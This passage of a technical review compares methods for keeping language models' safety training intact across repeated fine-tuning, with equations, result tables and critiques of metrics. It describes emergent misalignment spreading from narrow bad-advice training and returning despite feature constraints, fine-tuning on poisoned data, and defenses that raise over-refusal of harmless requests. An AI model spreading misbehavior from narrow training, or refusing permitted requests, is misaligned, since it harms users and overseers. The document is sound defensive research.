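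SafeAnchor's developers compared it with the older defenses, and it beat all of them. Because they were testing their own method, they had little reason to tune the older defenses carefully, though they gave every method the same LoRA settings.

Their main measure is a safety score out of 100, where higher is safer:

safety = (R + T + (100 − B)) / 3

R is the percentage of requests the model refuses out of 200 harmful ones from HarmBench, a standard collection. T is the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and B measures social bias.

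This score is not a great measure of whether safety training survives, because refusal makes up only a third of it. A model that went from refusing every harmful request to refusing none would lose just 33 points. The undefended model lost 47.8 points over the first three subjects, so it must also have become a lot less truthful, more biased, or both. Guo and colleagues don't report the three parts separately or measure over-refusal.

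The starting score of 91.4 is odd too. Even with perfect refusal and no bias, the model would need a truthfulness score of 74 to reach it, which seems very high for a small model from 2023. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues also give 91.4 as the model's original refusal rate. The differences between methods are probably more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

A second measure counts only refusals. After the first three subjects, Guo and colleagues searched for strings of characters that would break each model's refusals and added them to 100 harmful requests. They ran the search for only 20 steps instead of the usual 500, so these refusal rates are higher than a full attack would leave.

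### How the borrowed defenses work

Vaccine, the immunization method that trains a model to keep refusing even when its activations are disturbed, was the only defense that Guo and colleagues applied just once. They immunized the model before the medicine update and applied no defense afterwards, as Vaccine's designers intended.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) reported in *Vaccine* that their defense weakened as the fine-tuning data grew. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on movie reviews with 5% harmful examples mixed in. With 500 examples, the immunized model gave harmful answers to 41.4% of malicious requests, against 49.6% for a model with ordinary safety training. With 2,500 examples, the figures were 55.4% and 61.4%. Vaccine still helped, but the immunized model was now worse than the ordinary model had been after 500 examples.

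Safe LoRA works after training has finished. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two published versions of a model, the safety-trained chat version and the base version that came before it. For each layer they compute

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned
C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. They then multiply the fine-tuning update ΔW by C, which keeps mainly the parts that lie along directions where V is large. If the result points in a very different direction from the original update, with a cosine below a threshold τ, then C ΔW replaces ΔW in that layer. Otherwise the update stays as it was.

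Safe LoRA needs no safety examples and no extra training. It assumes that V represents safety, but V also contains everything else that turned the base model into a chatbot, including its ability to follow instructions. In these tests, a single job of training Llama-2 on Alpaca raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 86.67%, and Safe LoRA reduced it to 6.67%. For a sequence of subjects, Guo and colleagues applied the projection again after each one.

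SafeGrad acts at every training step. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute one gradient g_u from the user's data and another, g_s, from a small set of safety examples. If the two point in opposing directions, meaning that g_u · g_s is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the user's gradient:

g_u′ = g_u − (g_u · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s

The update then moves the model's parameters in the direction opposite to g_u′ + ρ g_s, where ρ sets the weight given to safety. The safety gradient g_s is computed from the difference between the model's next-word probabilities and those of the original safe model, and stepping against it reduces that difference. When a quarter of the training data was harmful, 4.2% of the resulting model's answers were unsafe, compared with 53.8% without a defense.

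Medicine and law test SafeGrad differently, because harmless data hardly conflicts with safety by this measure. Yi and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients when none of the user's data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. The projection therefore has almost nothing to remove when the data is harmless. Any benefit from SafeGrad on a sequence of harmless subjects probably comes from its other term, which steadily pulls the model towards the safe one.

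If so, it matters a lot which model serves as the reference. Yi and colleagues use a frozen one. Guo and colleagues report recomputing the safety gradient for each subject, but they don't say whether the reference stayed frozen. If they used a rolling reference, updated after each subject, any safety lost while training on medicine would also have been missing from the reference used for law.

The simplest defense was to include safety examples as 10% of each subject's training data. Guo and colleagues also tried two methods for stopping models from forgetting earlier tasks. Researchers had developed both methods without considering refusals.

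Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value that weight i had after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues liken this to attaching a spring to every weight, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. For a third task, they add more springs.

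EWC protects performance on whatever data the developer used to compute F. Guo and colleagues recomputed F for each subject and describe EWC as protecting earlier tasks, but they mention no safety examples. If F came from medical questions, EWC protected refusals only where they happened to share weights with medicine. Alssum and colleagues set out to preserve safety itself with EWC and similar methods, and found that these methods did so on single tasks.

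A strong penalty on changing weights can also stop the model from learning. When Huang and colleagues compared EWC with Vaccine, the share of harmful answers under EWC stayed at 50.6% regardless of how many movie reviews they trained on. But the EWC model got 5.8% of a set of math problems right, compared with 23.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces O-LoRA, which trains a new pair of LoRA matrices for each task and freezes the earlier pairs. Its penalty, Σ ‖Aᵢᵀ A_t‖², grows when the new task's matrix A_t overlaps with an earlier one Aᵢ, which pushes each task toward its own directions in weight space. O-LoRA does not protect the safety training, which is in the original weights rather than in an earlier adapter. During the first task there are no earlier adapters, so the penalty is zero.

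### The scores

Before any of this training, the model's safety score was 91.4 and its average score on the three subjects was 38.2. Afterwards:

| Defense | When it acts | Safety score | Score on the subjects | Refusals under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.6 | 62.7 | 31.2 |
| O-LoRA | During each subject | 48.7 | 60.1 | 34.8 |
| EWC | During each subject | 52.1 | 59.4 | 36.4 |
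| Vaccine | Once, before medicine | 58.9 | 58.6 | 46.5 |
| Safe LoRA | After each subject | 61.3 | 57.8 | 44.7 |
| 10% safety data | During each subject | 64.8 | 60.9 | 49.3 |
| SafeGrad | During each subject | 67.4 | 59.2 | 54.6 |

SafeGrad prevented about half of the loss, and O-LoRA about a tenth. Mixing in safety data came close to SafeGrad and let the model learn more, a good result for such a crude method. The methods ranked almost the same under the attack, so the ranking isn't just a product of the odd composite score. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, where Guo and colleagues left out Vaccine and O-LoRA, the remaining methods ranked in the same order, with scores ranging from 39.2 with no defense to 63.8 with SafeGrad.

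They followed the two best of these defenses through all five subjects:

| Safety score after | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |

After fine-tuning on medicine, the model defended with SafeGrad had lost 7.3 points, which a provider running a single job might well accept. But it lost another 6 to 9 points with each of the other subjects, about a tenth of its remaining score, and the decline showed little sign of stopping. The undefended model fell below 54.3 partway through its third subject, so SafeGrad delayed the damage by two or three subjects.

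Some of the loss of safety may come from harsher training rather than from the sequence of updates. Guo and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002, twenty times the rate in the original tests of Vaccine and SafeGrad and four times the rate Hsu and colleagues used on Llama-2. Higher learning rates tend to damage refusals more, which could explain why SafeGrad lost safety in the first subject despite doing so well in its own paper. The higher rate explains less well why a model that kept most of its safety through training on medicine went on losing it at the same pace.

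### Six orders without a defense

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained undefended models to complete Python code, summarize German text and answer science questions, in all six possible orders. They report ASR by itself, on 240 HarmBench requests. Before training, it was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.

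| Order | Mistral ASR after each task (%) | Llama ASR after each task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 59.2, 72.5, 76.2 | 30.4, 30.4, 43.3 |
| German, code, science | 68.3, 66.2, 74.6 | 28.7, 30.4, 52.1 |
| Code, science, German | 59.2, 75.0, 73.8 | 30.4, 34.6, 33.8 |
| Science, code, German | 65.4, 62.5, 62.5 | 10.4, 22.1, 27.9 |
| German, science, code | 68.3, 75.8, 67.1 | 28.7, 38.8, 24.6 |
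| Science, German, code | 65.4, 72.9, 57.9 | 10.4, 22.1, 19.6 |

Both models ended up less safe than they started, whatever the order of the updates. Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT also got worse in every order, though only from 2.1% to between 5.8% and 15.4%.

Some tasks undid part of the damage from earlier ones. When Mistral learned code last, after science and German, its ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9%, although no order got a model back to where it started. A model just trained on code may also answer harmful requests badly instead of refusing them, which would lower ASR without restoring any caution. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, by contrast, the undefended model lost more safety with each of the first three subjects, and they describe the erosion as compounding.

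Safety can also erode when every update covers the same subject. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained Mistral and Llama on one part after another. The attack success rate rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

Part of this erosion might be welcome. Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests written to look dangerous fell from 72.4% before training to 12.3% after three tasks with no defense, averaged across the six orders. The training made Llama less cautious overall, and the safety score that Guo and colleagues used would have measured only the harmful part of that change.

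### Does the order matter?

On Llama, the final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending only on the order of the tasks. Guo and colleagues also tried all six orders of their first three subjects and concluded that order makes little difference, since their undefended model always finished with a safety score between 40.5 and 44.9.

The training settings can't explain the disagreement, because they are almost identical: 5,000 examples per task, three passes, batches of 16, the same peak learning rate, and LoRA matrices of the same width on the same parts of the model. Random variation between seeds is also an unlikely explanation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran most orders with one seed, but when they repeated one order with three seeds, Llama's final ASR had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points.

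The composite score hides some of the effect of order. If refusals varied by 32.5 points between orders, as Llama's did, and nothing else changed, a score that gives refusal a third of the weight would vary by about 11 points. That is more than the 4.4-point range Guo and colleagues saw, so an effect as large as Llama's would still be visible in the composite score unless changes in truthfulness and bias offset it. For Mistral, whose ASR varied by 18.3 points, the same calculation gives about 6, which is close to what they saw.

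The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the rest. The two task orders that ended with science questions did the most damage on both models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offer a reason in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). They found that training examples with large gradients do more damage to safety. Examples that demand a word or a letter produce large gradients because a chat model tends to give long answers. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) found that task order affects how much safety training a model forgets, and suggested that tasks with a similar format interfere less with each other.

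Medical exam questions and legal reasoning are more alike than Python and German summaries, so reordering them changes less. Still, of the six orders Guo and colleagues tried, the two that ended with medical questions had the lowest scores, 40.5 and 41.3. The gap is small but in the same direction.

When Llama learned science first, its attack success rate (ASR) rose by only 4.6 points. When it learned science last, the same examples raised ASR by 12.9 points in one task order and 21.7 in the other. Format therefore can't fully explain the increases, and earlier training seems to have made Llama's refusals easier to weaken.

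The models also differ. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders only on Llama-2, which neither of the other researchers used. They could settle part of the dispute with little work by publishing the refusal rates from those runs without the other two components.

It is safer to assume that the order of updates matters for a self-updating model. Its provider often can't choose what users will ask for next, and a test on one convenient sequence could be badly misleading. Testing Llama only on science, then German, then code would have shown less than half the damage that another order caused.

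### Safe LoRA on the second sequence

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested Safe LoRA on three of the six orders, using a threshold of 0.5 throughout. They finished all the undefended training before applying the projection to the saved updates, so they never trained a repaired model on a new task.

On Llama, Safe LoRA lowered average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. Before any fine-tuning, these figures were 5.8% and 72.4%, so the projection moved both slightly more than halfway back to their original values. One would expect this if Safe LoRA had simply undone about half of the training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure how well the projected models performed their tasks, so this explanation is a guess, but Safe LoRA did have the lowest subject score of any defense in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

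The projection didn't help on Mistral, where ASR averaged 72.4% with it and 69.6% without it. A threshold of 1.0, which replaces every update with its projected version, cut ASR from 77.5% to 50.4% in the one order tested, close to Mistral's starting 52.1%. Again, there is no measurement of how well the model still performed its tasks.

A fixed threshold makes this a rather harsh test. Hsu and colleagues needed to project about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 and 35% in Llama-3, and *SafeMERGE* (2025), which compares Safe LoRA with a newer method, tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 for each model. A provider could retune the threshold after every update, but would have to measure safety, over-refusal and task performance each time.

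### Renewing the protection

Single-task defenses slow the loss of safety over a sequence of updates but don't stop it. Even with the best of them, the safety score fell from 91.4 to 54.3 over five subjects.

The three safety defenses that Guo and colleagues renewed with each subject all scored higher than Vaccine, which they applied once. The advantage is clear for SafeGrad and the added safety data. For Safe LoRA it is 2.4 points, not much more than the variation between seeds, and Vaccine did slightly better than Safe LoRA under attack. Renewing a defense is not enough if it preserves the wrong thing, which is most likely why EWC and O-LoRA did worse than Vaccine even though they acted on every subject. SafeGrad and the added data both use safety examples to help shape every update.

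These comparisons vary both the timing of a defense and its type, so they can't separate the two effects. Guo and colleagues didn't run the cleaner test, which would compare a model immunized with Vaccine only before medicine with one immunized before every subject. Repeating the immunization loses the compute savings of doing it once, but those savings matter less to the provider of a self-updating model, who has one model to protect rather than one for every customer.

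The provider would also have to decide when to renew the protection. Guo and colleagues could renew it whenever training on a subject ended, but a model that learns from a mixed stream of users has no such boundaries. Recomputing everything after each five-hour update like Cursor's may not be justified, but a month may be too long to wait.

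## Recomputing what to protect after each update

How often a provider must renew a defense depends partly on why old defenses stop working. Many defenses keep certain parts of the model fixed, chosen in advance. Later training can change which parts matter for good behavior, so the model can lose that behavior even while the constraint works as designed.

### A constraint that held while misbehavior returned

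The clearest example comes from a related problem called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving wrong financial advice, can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to stop the bad behavior from spreading by restraining 20 of the model's internal features during fine-tuning. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to stand for one idea.

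To find the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a long list of values, most of them zero. Theirs covered layer 20 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned an unprotected copy of the model until it was misaligned and listed the features that had shifted most. They then tested whether each feature affected behavior, and kept it only if shifting it the same way in the original model caused misbehavior and reversing the shift in the misaligned copy improved behavior.

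During the protected run, a penalty acts on the chosen features only when they move the wrong way. For features that rise with misalignment, the training program adds this to the ordinary loss, averaged over the words of the answers:

λ Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²

Here z_k is the value of feature k in the model being trained, z_k⁰ is its value in a frozen copy of the original model given the same text, and λ sets the strength of the term. For features whose values fall as misalignment increases, the term works in the opposite direction.

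Without the penalty, one pass over 5,900 examples of bad financial advice raised misalignment on unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. The rate was 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 reduced misalignment to 3% without that increase in incoherence, and the model still learned its assigned task of giving bad financial advice.

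With further training, misalignment gradually came back even under strong penalties. After two passes with λ at 3,000, it was about 32%, higher than after one pass with a weaker penalty, though the comparison is rough because the learning rate schedules differed.

The penalty stayed near zero for the whole run, so the 20 features were still constrained and the misalignment had to be coming from somewhere else. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer above 20, so changes in the later layers weren't necessary. When they swapped in the original model's activations at layer 20 for each word of the answer, misalignment fell to 0%. Training had apparently rebuilt the bad behavior from other features at or before layer 20.

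A second search, run on the model after it had become misaligned again, found 20 more features with about 60% of the first set's power to steer behavior. Adding newly found features to the blocked set lowered misalignment throughout the longer runs. The improvement could have come from recomputing what to protect or from blocking more features, since the bigger set had 100 features instead of 20. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's shorter runs, bigger sets generally worked better no matter where the features came from. Comparing 100 old features with 100 refreshed ones would show whether recomputing itself helps.

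This is also a harsh test, because every training example rewards bad behavior and so pushes the model against the constraint. Training a model on tax law would not create that pressure, so a fixed constraint might last much longer or never fail.

### Why old measurements go out of date

Harmless training can reach safety behavior even if it sets off in a safe direction, according to a theory that Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) present in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by

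θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2) H g + smaller terms

If g has no component along the directions that affect refusals, the first term is harmless. But H g can still have such a component, so the path curves towards the sensitive directions. Movement along them grows with t². The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴, so training twice as long multiplies the damage by 16. This holds only early in training, while the approximation is good.

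Springer and colleagues conclude that a projection, a rule that removes the sensitive part of an update, fails unless the defender keeps updating it. The t⁴ result doesn't quite establish this, because it describes training without corrections along the way. Removing the sensitive part of every gradient would remove the effect of the curve too. A fixed projection could still fail if the sensitive directions turn as the weights change. The paper's experiments measure these directions beforehand. The directions' overlap with an update mostly separates damaging datasets from mild ones in full fine-tuning, but not clearly with LoRA.

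In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SafeAnchor, fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rates rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. In one weight matrix of the last layer, sensitivity to the most damaging direction rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They did not measure whether that direction itself changed, so a defender's old measurements would have understated the danger but might still have identified the right direction to protect.

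### How SafeAnchor works

SafeAnchor, the method that Guo and colleagues designed for a sequence of subjects, measures the sensitive directions again after each one. It starts from 500 examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. For each example n, the program computes the gradient g_n of the log-probability of the right answer with respect to the LoRA matrices attached to one weight table. It then averages the products:

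F = (1/500) Σ g_n g_nᵀ

This is the empirical Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue measures how much a small move in that direction changes the probabilities of the right answers. SafeAnchor keeps directions in order of eigenvalue, largest first, until their eigenvalues add up to 90% of the total. On average, this takes about 8 of the 131,072 directions for a typical table. They form the safety subspace, the directions along which changes most affect safety behavior.

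Averaging products of gradients finds directions that averaging the gradients themselves would miss. If one example has a gradient of +3 along some direction and another has −3, the average gradient is 0 but the average square is 9. SafeGrad uses an average gradient and removes part of the task gradient only when the two conflict. SafeAnchor blocks movement along a sensitive direction whichever way the task gradient points, which probably explains much of its advantage on harmless subjects.

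If the columns of V are the protected directions, the training program replaces each task gradient g with

g̃ = g − V Vᵀ g

Removing the whole component can make some tables hard to train, so SafeAnchor puts a share α of it back:

ĝ = g̃ + α V Vᵀ g, with α = max(0, 1 − 0.5 tr F)

The trace tr F is the sum of the eigenvalues of F. When safety hardly depends on a table, the trace is small and α is close to 1, so the projection barely restricts training there. When the trace is 2 or more, α is 0 and the projection is strict.

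Take a model with only two weights. Suppose F has eigenvalues 1.35 and 0.15, and the first belongs to the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). That direction accounts for 90% of the total, so SafeAnchor protects it alone. Now let the task gradient be g = (2, 1). Its component along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so

g̃ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new gradient is at right angles to v, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Learning pays for this. For a small step, the task loss falls in proportion to g · g̃, which is 1, where the original gradient would have given g · g = 5. The trace is 1.5, so α = 0.25, and the relaxed gradient is

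ĝ = (0.8, −0.6) + 0.25 × (1.2, 1.6) = (1.1, −0.2)

Progress on the task doubles to 2, and a quarter of the push along v comes back.

Some movement along v probably remains in practice, even without relaxation. Guo and colleagues train with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step, and they appear to project the gradient before this rescaling. If the rescaling turned (0.8, −0.6) into (1, −1), the step would have a component of 0.2 along v. That is still far less than the 1.4 that a rescaled step of (1, 1) would have without the projection.

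SafeAnchor also adds a small penalty, the anchor loss, for changing the model's answers to the safety examples. The loss measures change from the model as it was before training on the current subject, so the reference changes with each new subject.

After each subject, the program tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has dropped below 95% of the original model's, the program trains the model for 200 repair steps on a mixture of safety examples and the subject's data, and for up to 200 more if needed. Because the threshold is based on the original model's refusal rate, the test also catches small losses that add up over several subjects.

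Finally, the program computes F again on the updated model and combines the new directions with the old. It then finds the main directions of the combined set and keeps enough of them to cover 90% of the variation. If an old direction and its replacement have a cosine of 0.9, the midpoint between them covers 95% of their variation, so the program keeps the midpoint and drops the difference. The protected set therefore follows the model with a slight lag and doesn't grow.

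### What each part adds

After medicine, law and code, SafeAnchor's safety score on Llama-2 was 85.2, down from 91.4 before training and well above SafeGrad's 67.4. On Mistral it was 82.6, down from 88.7. To separate the contributions, Guo and colleagues added the parts to Llama-2's training one at a time:

| Version | Safety score | Score on the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 43.6 | 62.7 |
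| Measures the directions but doesn't use them | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| Adds strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxes the projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Adds the anchor loss | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Adds testing and repair (full SafeAnchor) | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full SafeAnchor, but never measures again | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the projection. Even with directions measured only once, SafeAnchor beats SafeGrad by almost 13 points. Measuring them again adds 5.1 points, cutting the loss of safety from 11.3 points to 6.2. That is a large gain for two refreshes; the third, after code, comes too late to affect the result. Remeasuring doesn't lower performance on the subjects, and it took about 12 minutes each time.

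Relaxing the projection improved safety as well as learning. This is odd because it lets some of the dangerous component back in. One possible explanation, which Guo and colleagues don't test, is that a strict projection forces the model to learn through larger changes elsewhere, and those changes cause damage too. That would be a mild version of what happened in BLOCK-EM.

Over five runs of three subjects each, the refusal rate fell below the threshold and needed repair only three times, once after law and twice after code. Repairs of 200 steps raised it by 2.7 points on average. Doubling the steps added only another 0.2 points and made the subject score slightly worse. Because refusals make up a third of the average safety score, three such repairs should raise that score by only about half a point. The 1.5-point gain in the table must therefore come partly from better truthfulness, less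 bias or chance.

With an original refusal rate of 91.4%, SafeAnchor's repair threshold is 86.8%, and every repair brought the model back above it. Refusals can therefore have fallen by at most 4.6 points, which would lower the safety score by 1.5 points. The score fell by 6.2 points, so if the final refusal rates match the ones that the monitor recorded, about three quarters of the loss was in truthfulness and bias, which the monitor never checks.

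In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) use Fisher information to penalize movement along sensitive directions instead of blocking it. In their example, with eigenvalues of 9 and 1, moving the weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂ along the two directions incurs a penalty of 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². The model can still make a sensitive change if doing so lowers the task loss enough. They compute the Fisher matrix from the task loss, which is a strange choice because it finds the directions that matter to the task, but they report that moving along those directions also damages refusals.

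In tests on Llama 3, Das and colleagues' method reduced safety degradation by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But it measures the directions to protect only once and reuses them, and they leave continual learning to future work. Because the method penalizes movement along those directions but doesn't prevent it, each update can move the model a little further. Nobody has compared the method with SafeAnchor on the same sequence of updates.

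### From five updates to thirty

When Guo and colleagues continued to five subjects, SafeAnchor's safety score fell from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4 and finally 81.6, an average loss of 1.96 points per update.

If the model went on losing 1.96 points each time, the score would halve after 45.7 / 1.96, or about 23 updates. If it lost a constant share of what remained, the share kept per update would be

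(81.6 / 91.4)^(1/5) ≈ 0.978

and the score would halve after ln 2 / 0.0227, or about 31 updates. SafeGrad's figures are 6 and 7.

This is only an illustration, since nobody has tested SafeAnchor past five updates. The data also don't show which curve is right. After ten updates the two predictions would be 71.8 and 72.9, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs, so it would take around twenty updates to tell them apart.

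How long 23 updates take depends on how much training counts as one update. If an update is as long as the training on one subject here, a model that trains for 50 steps a day would take about 14 months to complete 23 updates, while a provider that completed an update every five hours would take less than five days.

More hopefully, because the repair threshold is tied to the original model, refusals could level off just above it while the rest of the score keeps falling. A provider would then need more and more repairs to keep refusals at that level, and could watch for that increase. Guo and colleagues could check this by publishing the refusal rates and repair counts they already have for all five subjects.

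### Running out of room to learn

The model can't freely use protected directions for learning, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a long enough sequence of updates could use up the free ones. By simple counting, this is a remote worry. If every update added 8 new protected directions and kept all the old ones, using up all 131,072 directions would take 16,384 updates, or more than nine years at one every five hours. SafeAnchor doesn't keep all the old ones. The number of protected directions stayed at about 8 through the first three subjects, and their orientation changed only slowly, with an average cosine of 0.82 between the first set and the last.

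Counting directions ignores that some are more useful than others. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the difference between a safety-trained model and its base version and found the directions in which it was largest. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on math problems mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed those directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and math ability fell together. Compared with removing random directions, removing the supposed safety directions hurt math more and reduced harmfulness no faster. They conclude that these are the directions in which the model learns most effectively, whether it is learning something good or bad.

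SafeAnchor's results partly support this. Strict projection removed about 0.006% of the directions for each table, but the model's gain on the three subjects fell from 24.5 points to 20.1, an 18% loss. Removing 8 random directions would have reduced it far less.

This doesn't show that SafeAnchor's claims about safety are wrong. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by a different method, removed between 1% and 99% of them, and did so after training, when the model could no longer learn the same thing another way. SafeAnchor projects during training, and with relaxation it came within 1.3 points of undefended fine-tuning. After five subjects it was slightly ahead, at 58.9 against 57.8. These results show no sign of crowding yet, though a combined score is a poor way to detect it. A better test would look only at the newest subject, comparing how well models learn it with and without protection,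 and check whether the gap widens from the fifth subject to the fiftieth.

Keeping the protected set small is risky because the merge can discard an old direction that looks unimportant now, and training on a later subject may disturb the behavior that depended on it. A provider could protect more directions by raising the cutoff. Raising it from 90% to 95% increased the safety score from 85.2 to 85.9 but lowered the subject score from 61.4 to 59.8. That is a poor trade after three subjects, though it may be a better one after thirty.

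### Larger models and full training

Guo and colleagues tested SafeAnchor on two models of about 7 billion parameters, using only LoRA and training only the attention tables, which control how the model combines information from different words. Guo, Chen and colleagues measured the sharp change in a different kind of table, which SafeAnchor's training never touched. They also found that LoRA limits the early loss of refusals but protects less as the fine-tuning data grows. For both reasons, it is risky to assume SafeAnchor would do as well on a model like Cursor's Composer, whose updates change all the weights.

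Storage would be a problem too. With LoRA, storing 8 directions for each of Llama-2's 128 attention tables takes about 134 million numbers. Storing 8 directions for each of the full tables would take about 17 billion, more than twice the size of the model, even without counting the other tables. A provider would need a compressed approximation, and might need more than 8 directions.

The refresh can also happen partway through a subject. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, protecting general abilities during safety training. Its method recomputes the protected directions every K steps within a single run, and each refresh takes only a few extra gradient computations on small batches. SafeAnchor's measurement uses 500 examples and is slower, but a provider could run it on a fixed schedule, or whenever a quick check on a few dozen examples showed that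 the sensitive directions had changed.

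## Replaying safety examples during each update

In replay, the provider stores examples of good behavior, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, and trains the model on them again during every update. This doesn't require finding the sensitive directions in the model's weights. When Guo and colleagues made such examples 10% of the training data, the safety score still fell from 91.4 to 50.9 over five subjects. Other experiments got much better results with different examples and training methods.

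### Treating lost safety as forgetting

Alssum and colleagues assume that a model loses its refusals for the same reason it loses any other skill. They treat fine-tuning as a continual-learning problem, with safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second, and test existing continual-learning methods on it.

The best of these was dark experience replay (DER). Before the update, the program runs the safety-trained model on each stored request and refusal and records the logits, which are the scores the model gives to every possible next word before turning them into probabilities. During the update it minimizes, on average over both sets of examples,

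L(θ) = CE(f_θ(x), y) + λ ‖f_θ(x_s) − z‖²

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for imitating the customer's answers y. The second term compares f_θ(x_s), the current model's logits on a stored example, with z, the logits recorded earlier. It is zero when the two are identical.

Suppose only two first words are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the safe model gives them logits of 5 and 1. It then refuses 98% of the time. If training on tax law moves the logits to 3 and 2, that drops to 73%. A test that always takes the likelier word would show no change, but the squared error between the old and new logits has risen from 0 to 5, so DER starts pulling the model back before its behavior visibly changes.

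### One task at a time

Alssum and colleagues safety-trained the base version of Llama-2 on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on math, movie reviews or code. They stored 250 safety examples for math and reviews and 500 for code. In a second round of tests, they replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful examples.

They compared DER with several other continual-learning methods:

- Refresh Learning also replays examples, but takes a small unlearning step before each training step so that the model doesn't memorize old data.
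- A-GEM uses the stored examples to compute a safety gradient and, like SafeGrad, removes the part of the task gradient that opposes it.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no examples. It keeps the model's final activations on the customer's own data close to those of the safe model.
- MagMax merges weights after training, keeping the largest change to each one.

The tests on poisoned data also included Safe LoRA, simple mixing of safety examples into the training data, and Lisa, which alternates between safety training and training on the customer's task. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

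| Method | Math | Reviews | Code | Math, poisoned | Reviews, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | – | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
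| Safe LoRA | – | – | – | 24.4 | 72.4 | 35.5 |
| Mixed-in safety data | – | – | – | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Lisa | 0.0 | – | – | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

Dark Experience Replay (DER) kept the attack success rate below 1% on clean data and only slightly reduced how well the model learned new tasks. Math accuracy was 22.0% with DER and 24.8% without it, and accuracy fell less on reviews and code. Refresh Learning was slightly safer but reduced accuracy on reviews by 8.1 points.

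The LwF figures for poisoned data are identical to those for clean data on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error. When Alssum and colleagues raised the harmful share of the math data to 20%, LwF's ASR rose to 55.6%. DER's ASR was 3.5% at that share and only 4.8% at 30%.

DER also needed surprisingly few examples. With 50 stored examples in place of 250, ASR on poisoned math data was 3.5% instead of 2.3%.

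After training on the poisoned data, over-refusal was worse in the DER models, which refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% for the undefended models. Alssum and colleagues don't report the rate before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved caution the models already had. It may also have made them more cautious, because every stored example is a refusal and nothing in the loss preserves their willingness to answer.

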